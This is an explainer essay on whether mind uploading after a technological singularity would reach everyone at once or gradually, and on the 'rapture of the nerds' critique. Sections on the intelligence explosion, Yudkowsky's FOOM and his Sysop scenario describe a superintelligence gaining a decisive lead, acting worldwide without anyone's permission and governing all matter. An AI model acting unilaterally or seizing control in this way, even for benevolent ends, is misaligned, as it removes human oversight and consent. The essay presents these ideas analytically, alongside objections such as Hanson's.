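# Would everyone be uploaded at once after a singularity, or gradually? The debate and the "rapture of the nerds" critique

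## What the singularity and mind uploading are, and the two pictures of what follows

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than humans drive technical change too fast for people to predict or follow. Nobody has uploaded a person yet, and people still dispute whether a singularity is coming. Writers on the future have linked the two ideas since at least the late 1980s. Those who take both seriously disagree about how uploading would follow a singularity. Some expect that soon after machines pass human intelligence, nearly everyone will move into computers and live in a virtual utopia. Others think that uploading, if it comes at all, will reach a few people first and the rest slowly or never. Some of these doubters mock the first view as the "rapture of the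 nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will take the faithful to heaven at the end of time.

### The singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once something smarter than humans drives progress, progress will go much faster, partly because it will include making still smarter things even faster. He called this a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded", so people living before it have no good way to predict life after it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

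The singularity rests on an older idea, usually called the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

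People use the word "singularity" loosely, which confuses arguments about what happens "after" it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses. The loose sense covers any technical change fast enough to have unpredictable consequences. The strictest means a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, he thought, is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without a "speed explosion" in which ever-faster computers shorten the time it takes to design their successors. Chalmers also left the pace open. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI smarter than any human, and then to AI vastly smarter than any human, with each step coming "soon after" the last. By "soon after" he meant within decades, although he thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess.

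For that reason it is clearer to measure time from the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in that work. Deep Blue, the computer that played chess better than the best humans, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Chalmers set a higher standard, which no existing system meets. He said a superintelligence should be at least as far above the smartest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse.

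A partial form of Good's loop is already running, so what follows from it is no longer a question only for science fiction. In January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for the products of the AI company Anthropic, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

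### Uploading and emulation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described probably the most famous uploading procedure in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*. The patient lies awake with an open skull while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing among the neurons there. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models that layer of tissue, then adjusts the program until its output matches the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to let the program briefly stand in for the tissue, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue it replaced, and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body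 dies, and the mind runs on a computer that the surgeon connects to a new body.

Moravec's surgeon checks the model against the signals inside the brain, layer by layer, which is a much stricter test than matching what the patient says and does. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. The noun "upload" means the running emulation of a particular person.

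Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a case that falls short of emulation. Suppose an engineer trains a language model on a woman's diary. The model may copy her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain. A true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation, following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008.

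The debate over whether uploading would be sudden or gradual is about emulations. If a convincing imitation also counted as an upload, a company could upload anyone with a large enough email archive this year, and there would be little left to debate about timing.

### Three ways to upload a person

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers described three forms that the procedure might take. (The text is an excerpt from his 2010 paper.)

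**Destructive uploading** starts with a preserved brain. In Chalmers's version, technicians freeze the brain and work through it layer by layer, recording the positions and connections of the neurons and other relevant parts. They then load this into a computer model that also includes an accurate account of how neurons behave. He reported that it was widely believed this form may be the first to become feasible. Researchers already slice and scan small animal brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers fix the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one section to the next. The resulting map leaves out much of how the neurons behave, so an emulation also needs recordings of activity from living brains, or some way to infer that activity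 from structure.

In **gradual replacement**, which Chalmers calls gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, learns its connections, and takes over its job. It then moves to another neuron and repeats the process until none of the originals remain. Whether anyone could build such devices depends on nanotechnology. Moravec's surgery is similar but works on layers of tissue instead of single neurons. Gradual replacement destroys the original brain, as slicing does, but the brain keeps working throughout. For this reason, Chalmers considers it the safest form of uploading for anyone who worries about whether the upload would be the same person.

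**Nondestructive uploading** leaves the brain intact. The replacement devices might do this if they only observed neurons and learned from them without replacing them. Chalmers's "holy grail" is a scanner that works from outside the head, like a hospital MRI machine, but in enough detail to record what individual neurons and synapses are doing. He saw no sign that such technology was coming soon.

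A nondestructive upload leaves two versions of the person, one biological and one digital. "Everyone gets uploaded" could therefore mean that everyone has a digital copy while the originals carry on with their lives, or that people now exist only in digital form. People who talk about a virtual utopia nearly always mean the second, but perfect scanners might produce only the first.

Chalmers also discussed two ways in which people who die before the technology exists might still be uploaded. Their brains could be stored at low temperature and scanned later, though he said nobody knew whether the storage would keep enough of the relevant structure. Their brains could also be reconstructed from records such as medical scans, video, writings and other people's memories, which is much more speculative than scanning an existing brain. He thought it "not out of the question" that a superintelligence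 could get a long way with these records, perhaps close to a working duplicate of the original brain.

### The two pictures

Sudden universal uploading is the view that nearly everyone would move into a computer within a few years, or less, of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the ideas behind this view. He thought the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, including uploading and fully realistic virtual reality. He also thought the last stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that a superintelligence could give people indefinite lifespans by offering them "the option to upload ourselves". But he didn't claim that everyone would take the option, or say how soon people would upload. The public often hears the more sweeping version from sceptics. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, for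 instance, describes believers who expect smarter machines to succeed one another in weeks or days, and who hope to send their consciousness from "virtual paradise to virtual paradise" and never face death.

In a gradual rollout, uploading would reach people in stages over decades, and perhaps never reach everyone. The writer Damien Broderick argued in *Racing toward the spike* (2004) that once uploading works and proves tolerable or even enjoyable, at least some people will upload. How fast the rest follow depends on the cost of uploading a person and running them afterwards. Computing should be far cheaper by then, but not free.

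These definitions leave a gap between them. A rollout over fifteen years is plausible, but it would be too slow for the first view and rather quick for the second. Both views also assume that people survive the arrival of superintelligence and that the machines work for human benefit. A singularity guarantees neither, and Vinge himself named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

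The word "gradual" can also confuse, because it describes both gradual replacement, a procedure on one brain, and gradual rollout, the spread of uploading through a population. The two are independent. In one of Chalmers's examples, doctors replace 1% of a man's brain each month for 100 months. If all eight billion people on Earth began that treatment in the same week, the change would be slow for each person but sudden for humanity, since everyone would finish together a little over eight years later. A clinic that could slice and scan a preserved brain in one day would upload each patient abruptly, but at a thousand patients a day it would need roughly 22,000 years to upload eight billion people.

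### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument between the two camps goes wrong because a claim about one of these questions gets an answer about another:

1. *Arrival*: when will superintelligence exist?
2. *First upload*: how long after that will someone upload the first human being?
3. *Spread*: how long will it take to go from the first person to nearly everyone?
4. *Participation*: will everyone take part, or will some people refuse, or never get the offer?

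Both views are compatible with any arrival date for superintelligence. Someone who expects it in 2100 can believe in sudden universal uploading if they think nearly everyone will be uploaded by about 2105. The sudden view requires all three of the following: the first upload must come soon after superintelligence, uploading must spread quickly, and nearly everyone must take part. The gradual view can still be right if the first upload comes very early, as long as uploading spreads slowly or many people stay out.

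The first upload could even come before the singularity. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain, and so to upload themselves, before anyone built human-level AI. He thought the result could be a sharp transition to a world that uploads dominate. That transition concerns the number of uploads, whereas spread here means the number of people who have been uploaded, so it doesn't show that everyone would be uploaded at once. An upload is software, and Bostrom noted that once the first copy exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A few hundred people could therefore become billions of uploads while everyone else stayed as they were.

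In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could come as early as 2026. He guessed that it would then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. He called uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but thought technical and social obstacles would probably keep it from arriving in those 5 to 10 years. If powerful AI came in 2026, that would probably put uploading after about 2036.

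Amodei's "powerful AI" is a lower bar than Chalmers's superintelligence, but he assumed it would probably help to build still more powerful AI. He still expected uploading to be slow. He thought AI's help in building better AI would matter less than people imagine, because experiments and hardware take time however clever the designer is.

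## The case for uploading everyone at once

The case for sudden universal uploading has five steps. They come from several writers, and very few people have defended all of them together.

1. Once AI can do AI research, it sets off an intelligence explosion.
2. This leads to a superintelligence, whose abilities extend to biology and engineering.
3. The superintelligence soon works out how to scan and emulate a brain, and how to make enough scanners and computers for everyone.
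4. It is so far ahead that it, or whoever directs it, can act all over the world without anyone else's help or permission.
5. It is benevolent, and a benevolent system would not leave people to age and die while they wait.

If all five steps are true, everyone alive could get an offer to upload within a few years of superintelligence. But nearly everyone would be uploaded only if nearly everyone also accepted, and none of the five steps is a reason to expect that. Counting near-universal acceptance as a sixth step, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26% chance.

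### How AI could speed up its own development

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a very short argument for the first step in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once AIs as capable as humans take over that work, the first doubling takes two years, as before. But the AIs run on the chips they design, so they now think twice as fast and get through the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

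2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four years, because each term adds half of what remains. By this calculation, computers become infinitely fast four years after AI reaches human level.

The sum converges because Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each one takes 50% more thinking than the last. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows.

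The series also counts only thinking time, leaving out other delays such as the time factories need to make a new chip. If every doubling took at least a month, the AIs would never reach infinite speed, but uploading everyone doesn't require infinite speed. Ten doublings would make the AIs about a thousand times faster, and would take a little over four years with a one-month minimum or eleven years with a one-year minimum.

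Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose version also includes money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for yearly spending on AI computers. He then wrote two equations:

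d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. The second means computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that human researchers alone would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget.

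The size of the budget matters surprisingly little. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at starting prices, infinity is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget, it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth, about 21.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he thought the weak part was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. He compared the result to a single year that brought relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers.

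Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the doubling itself in a November reply on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. He wrote that computing power was not doubling every two years even then, and that memory bandwidth, for instance, was hardly rising. He expected parallel computers to bring a jump in computing power, followed by a wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers reached the limits of their methods.

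Yudkowsky soon backed away from the series too. In a 1998 post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he called it an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified endless doubling. But he thought an actual singularity would be faster, since the series left out nanotechnology and counted gains in speed but not in intelligence. He guessed that a singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first AI with greater-than-human scientific ability.

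Ten years later he was harsher about his old reasoning. In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that the question behind it, what happens when computers do the research on computers, sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him, although he still thought it pointed to a real feedback loop. In another 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect progress to drop to its 1998 pace. So faster computers may not help human chip designers very much, though that could be different if the designers themselves run on the chips.

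Yudkowsky has since relied on an argument that is more about intelligence than speed. He explained it to the science writer John Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and this makes it smart enough to find another improvement *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements grow into an intelligence explosion, but if *k* is below 1, they shrink toward zero. With *k* at 0.8, all the improvements add up to only five times the first. With *k* at 1.2, the twentieth improvement after the first is about 38 times as large as the first.

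Nobody knows what *k* is, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about it from computer chess. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted that chess computers' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, although computing power and the algorithms had both improved exponentially. That looks like strongly diminishing returns. Yudkowsky told Horgan that chess had not shown diminishing returns past the human level.

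Both can be right about the graph because the answer depends on its scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic, so every 100 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about 1.8. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But chess programs don't do research on chess programs, so chess can't show what *k* would be for AI research. AI now does a growing share of that research, which shows that part of the loop exists but not what *k* is.

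### What a century of thought in five weeks would allow

Speed could matter a great deal even without any gain in intelligence. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one, whether an upload or an AI, could do a century of thinking in a little over five weeks. A thousand such minds could do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking in the same time. If neuroscientists would need a century to work out how to emulate a brain, and would spend most of that time thinking, fast minds could finish the work soon after they first appear.

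Yudkowsky thought a thousandfold speedup was modest, because neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. At a million times human speed, a century of thought takes less than an hour. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He therefore considered the range from a week to a century narrow. He also said his argument didn't depend on a one-week explosion and would also hold if it took two years.

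I think the best answer to this is Hanson's, so far as it concerns AIs that redesign themselves.

Hanson replied that large numbers like these don't show how easy it is to find better designs for a mind. A transistor's switching speed also can't be converted into a speed of thought, because nobody knows how many sequential steps a good idea takes.

Faster minds would still have to wait for physical processes. Yudkowsky suggested a route to molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely) that started with ordering custom proteins over the internet, with a 72-hour turnaround. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, each delivery would feel like an eight-year wait. The speed argument is therefore strongest if fast minds would need few experiments.

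### Whether one system could get far enough ahead to act alone

If thousands of companies and governments shared the work of uploading everyone, they would have to settle prices, standards and laws in every country. A single system with an overwhelming lead could skip all of that. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether such a lead is likely, first in blog posts in 2008 and then in person in 2011.

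Yudkowsky expected what he called a "FOOM", in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. In 2011 he described it as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. He argued that a fairly small change to a mind can have enormous effects, since the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans have vastly more power than chimpanzees. He also thought AI projects were more like species than like trading economies, because each one wrote most of its own code and used little of what the others had learned.

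Hanson thought innovation almost never works like this. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If such a feedback loop could put a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community.

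Hanson also compared the great transitions of the past. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, but the first farmers did so only about half the time, because other people copied them and had children with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. He thought the advantage of being early had shrunk mainly because information had become easier to copy.

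Hanson calculated that an AI's capability would have to double about sixty times for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect all of that growth in one week. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold gain before the AI got nanotechnology, then more growth. Hanson still thought the scenario unlikely, but he was glad somebody was working on it.

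So far, the leading AI systems have come from several large companies using similar methods, which looks more like Hanson's picture than like a lone project in a basement. But this is weak evidence about a later stage in which AI does the research without people. If the leader's AIs ran 1,000 times faster than humans and its rivals still relied on human researchers, a six-month lead would give the leader 500 years of thinking at human speed.

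### The Sysop scenario

Yudkowsky (2001) also gave the fullest description of a benevolent system acting alone, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He called it the Sysop Scenario, after the "system operator" who runs a shared computer system. A superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space.

Yudkowsky wanted a single Sysop mainly because he thought having many separate ones would be dangerous. If every new superintelligence ran its own community of uploads, with its own rules, sooner or later one would attack and take over everyone who lacked perfect defences. Perfect defences would be dangerous too, because they could protect a community whose rulers create and torture trillions of people. A single Sysop could prevent both, and Yudkowsky thought it could otherwise stay out of the way. You could do what you liked with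 your own matter, but the Sysop would stop you from building a laser aimed at your neighbour's house.

He described the transition in four stages. The AI would first develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route. It would then become or build a Sysop, which would sweep the Earth with tiny machines. Finally, every living person would get a choice: upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system (the world population was then about six billion), stay behind on "Old Earth", or stay for a while to think about it. Wealth would make no difference, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for money.

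This plan would make everyone an *offer* at once. Yudkowsky set no deadline for accepting it and didn't predict how many people would. He suggested that if enough people wanted to stay, they should inherit the Earth, which is a tiny fraction of the mass in the solar system. He called people who choose to keep their human limits and twentieth-century technology "pedestrians", and insisted that they would still have rights. He also warned that all these speculations might be fundamentally wrong, and said that the AI's programmers shouldn't decide whether a Sysop was a good idea.

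A blog post, *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), describes Yudkowsky presenting the idea to five people at a conference in about 2001. The listeners objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Hanson made a similar objection in 2008 to Yudkowsky's later plans for a benevolent AI. He thought many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, however fair its makers tried to be.

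Yudkowsky answered that the present arrangement is hardly neutral, since everyone in it ages and dies. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so about 600 million could die during a ten-year wait for uploading. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths and cared about the people, it would need a very good reason to wait.

But this is an argument for ending unwanted death quickly, and uploading is only one way to do that. A superintelligence that could emulate a brain might also cure ageing, or preserve dying people until they had decided whether to upload. The argument gives a strong reason to hurry with uploading only if uploading is the quickest or safest way to save people. Another possible reason to upload everyone together is fairness, since the first uploads could otherwise gain an advantage over everyone else.

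### Kurzweil's gradual merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with mass uploading, mostly describes people merging with machines over many years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He expected billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, to work alongside people's neurons and extend their intelligence. He also thought uploading a person would be possible by the end of the 2030s.

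*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still predicts that nanobots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. Most of a person's thinking would then happen outside the original brain, though that person might never have "uploaded" on any particular day.

People adopt the technology over the sixteen years between human-level AI and the merger, which is fast by historical standards but is not one mass event. Yudkowsky doubted that merging would produce the first superhuman minds. He told Horgan that engineers could start fitting horses with robotic exoskeletons only about a hundred years after inventing the car, and that a car would outrun such a horse anyway.

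Chalmers argued that anyone who wants to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to leave their biological brain behind in the long run, either by replacing it bit by bit or by scanning it. This would push people towards uploading even if nobody organised it, but only those who wanted to keep up.

### Who holds the full view

None of these writers clearly holds the full view today. Yudkowsky came closest in 2001, though he still left people free to refuse. His other early writing was less hopeful. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) lists ways humans might live on after a singularity. In one, people upgrade themselves while copies of their old selves carry on as backups. Yudkowsky thought this outcome was probably the most fun for humans, but gave it a low probability.

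On his personal website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". That includes the 1996 series, the 1998 list and the Sysop. He still believed in a fast intelligence explosion but came to expect a bad result by default. By 2008 he thought that an AI built without deep insight would end up with the wrong values and keep them forever. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* describes his current position as "no AI at all".

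The others accept only parts of the case. Kurzweil expects nearly everything in it to become possible, but through a merger that takes years. Bostrom never claimed that everyone would accept the offer, and Amodei doubts that uploading will come in the first decade of powerful AI. Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is likely unless disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate effort prevents it, though it might take decades. Hanson takes uploads very seriously but rejects the idea that one system would probably get far enough ahead to run the world.

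## The "rapture of the nerds" critique and the replies to it

The "rapture of the nerds" joke combines four complaints: that the belief resembles religious prophecy, that people hold it because they fear death, that it requires hard advances in many fields at once, and that it draws attention away from present problems. These complaints need separate answers. For example, whether believers fear death has no bearing on whether a machine can scan a brain.

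### Where the phrase comes from

The apostle Paul wrote that the dead would rise and believers would change "in the twinkling of an eye". In the 1830s the preacher John Darby worked ideas like this into a timetable for the end of the world, which many American evangelicals still accept. In the usual version, Jesus suddenly takes living believers up to heaven and gives them immortal bodies, while everyone else stays behind and suffers years of disaster. Many other Christians, including Catholics, don't expect a separate event like this.

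People usually trace the phrase to Ken MacLeod's 1998 science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division*. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in it calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use and describes it as dismissive and ironic. People who borrow the line rarely mention that the nerds in the novel turn out to be right, since they did upload themselves and the uploads were conscious.

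Enthusiasts were making a similar joke about themselves around that time. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, reported that Extropians jokingly called the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". An Extropian glossary defined the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, noted that some enthusiasts had a consensus date for it, 2035, give or take a few years. So a critic may not have invented the comparison, even if MacLeod's wording is the one that lasted.

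Variants of the phrase followed. In 2008, IEEE Spectrum used "the rapture of the geeks" in the opening essay of a special issue on the singularity. In 2012, the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Its hero, Huw, is a Welsh technophobe who serves on a jury that decides which new technologies to allow on Earth. Not everyone in the novel uploads. According to the publisher's description in BookBeat's *Rapture of the Nerds*, Huw is one of about a billion "hominids" still on Earth at the end of the twenty-first century, and the rest have uploaded themselves to a cloud of tiny machines around the inner solar system.

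The comparison fits some uploading stories better than others. The Christian rapture takes only the faithful, whereas Yudkowsky's Sysop would have offered everyone the same choice and protected anyone who refused. Moravec's story is a closer match. In his later book *Robot*, he warned that more advanced minds might routinely eat humans who "dally too long" on Earth and use their matter and energy for other purposes.

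### Resemblance to religious prophecy

The religion scholar Robert Geraci has developed the comparison in the most detail. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil, that promise immortality through uploading. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduced the pattern to four features. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world made of computation, and they expect people to enter it by uploading.

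Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses have the same structure as the singularity story. In them, good people suffer in a corrupt world that God will soon replace, and the faithful will live in the new world in angelic bodies. The parallel includes resurrection, since Moravec and Kurzweil both expected future minds to recreate dead people as detailed simulations. Kurzweil has been open about the religious side of his ideas. He called his work a "spiritual quest", wrote about the need for a new religion, and put a joke picture of himself as a street-corner prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*.

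Geraci finds some evidence in Japan that religion helped shape the idea, and that the likeness isn't a coincidence. Japan's Shinto tradition attributes spiritual power to both natural and man-made objects. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In this view, machines join a world that is already sacred, and people don't have to leave their bodies. But this is one country, and Geraci describes such comparisons as tentative first steps.

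Some of the parallels people draw are weaker. First Things published *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* in May 2011, the day before a preacher's well-publicised date for the Second Coming. The piece's first parallel is that both events should happen at a specific moment. This describes the singularity poorly, because Vinge gave a window of 25 years and many writers expect a process with no single moment.

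Still, the resemblance is real, and Geraci thinks the public should know that these books carry religious ideas, whether or not their predictions come true. Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, arguing that because warnings about AI resemble earlier prophecies of doom, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Dismissing the singularity because of its religious roots is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. In 2011, Stross traced modern singularity beliefs back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who wanted humanity to resurrect the dead through science. A reader gave a good reply in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, suspecting guilt by association and asking whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

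A closer case comes from physics. Georges Lemaître, who proposed the theory that became the Big Bang, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but Hoyle was wrong to reject it.

Critics have a stronger argument when they use the resemblance to point to a record of failed predictions. People have often predicted that the world would soon be transformed, usually within their own generation, and it has never happened, so a new prediction of this kind should start with a low probability. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, in *The singularity and the rapture* (2012), compared Kurzweil with the evangelical author Hal Lindsey, who also forecast events within a generation, suggesting in 1970 that the final events might come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948.

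But it isn't obvious which group uploading belongs in. It also resembles heavier-than-air flight and nuclear energy, which many serious people dismissed until shortly before they arrived. The choice should depend on how the forecaster reached the prediction. Lindsey took his dates from scripture, and no experiment in 1975 could have shown whether he was on course. Predictions about uploading involve physical steps, such as scanning tissue and modelling neurons, that researchers can test on small animals. The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) argued similarly in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* that the singularity is about confidence in human science and technology, which is the opposite of faith in supernatural powers.

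That reply is only partly right, because people can be far too confident in human science, and a testable claim may not have been tested. But it does show why the resemblance to the rapture can't settle the matter. The resemblance is a good reason to ignore how certain a believer sounds and check the steps of the argument.

### What Szabo and Stross argued

Two of the best-known critics who used religious language mostly relied on arguments that had nothing to do with religion.

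Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" and a nifty way to market AI research to investors. He accepted that computers help to improve computers, and that this might speed up growth for a while. But he thought every such growth curve eventually flattens into an S-shape as it reaches physical limits. He also thought specialised machines would always beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, just as specialised workers and firms beat generalists in a modern economy. He called uploading entirely conjectural and said it might require simulating the brain's chemistry in infeasible detail.

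The point about S-curves is true, but uploading everyone would take a finite amount of computing, so it is only an obstacle if the curve flattens before reaching that amount. One reader replied that computing could double many more times before reaching the known physical limits. The point about specialisation looks weaker now that the leading AI systems are general ones, and the same model can write software, translate a contract and tutor a child. The point about chemistry could still turn out to be correct, but that depends on how neurons work, and calling anyone religious doesn't help to settle it.

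Stross's novel *Accelerando* is full of uploads, and readers kept assuming that he believed in what it described. He corrected them in June 2011 in an essay called "Three arguments against the singularity", which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted at length. He summarized his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist", but his full argument was much more cautious. He said he couldn't prove that a human-level AI wouldn't rapidly turn itself into something godlike, or that uploading wouldn't work. He called uploading "not obviously impossible unless you are a crude mind/body dualist" and thought it might eventually happen, although he expected fierce religious opposition.

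He did make one firm prediction about AI: "we're not going to see a hard take-off, or a slow take-off", meaning a fast or slow intelligence explosion. He expected helpful machines that sense what people need, with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He reasoned that people want machines to do useful work without having motives of their own, and that nobody wants a car that argues about where to go.

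A commenter under the essay replied that half a dozen people they could name would build such a machine tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". So far the commenter looks closer to the truth, since AI companies openly compete to build systems that pursue goals on their own and help to design their successors. Stross's prediction that there would be no take-off, even a slow one, now looks doubtful.

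His doubts about uploading don't depend on that prediction. He suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be the body and its surroundings, not the mind, because human intelligence evolved to run a body in a physical world. He also quoted Moravec, who wrote that a human mind in cyberspace would be as clumsy as a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins, and would face economic pressure to discard its simulated body. If so, a virtual paradise for recognisably human minds might be expensive to maintain.

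Stross ended by saying that he didn't rule any of these ideas out, but thought it unwise to live on the assumption that they would arrive in his lifetime. That is sensible advice, and it is compatible with a fairly high chance that uploading comes later. He was blunter in *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future, where the answer to "The Singularity?" is "Forget it." In a later talk, *dude you broke the future*, Stross (2018) called transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, a "warmed-over Christian heresy".

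### Heaven, extinction and the revival of 2026

The religious comparison came back in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his statement, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

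The same week, Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, discussed the old joke with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly thought the joke had some truth to it. He said people claim AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with "nothing in between", which seemed silly to him. Kelly is religious but doesn't believe in earthly paradises. He expects things to get better slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step.

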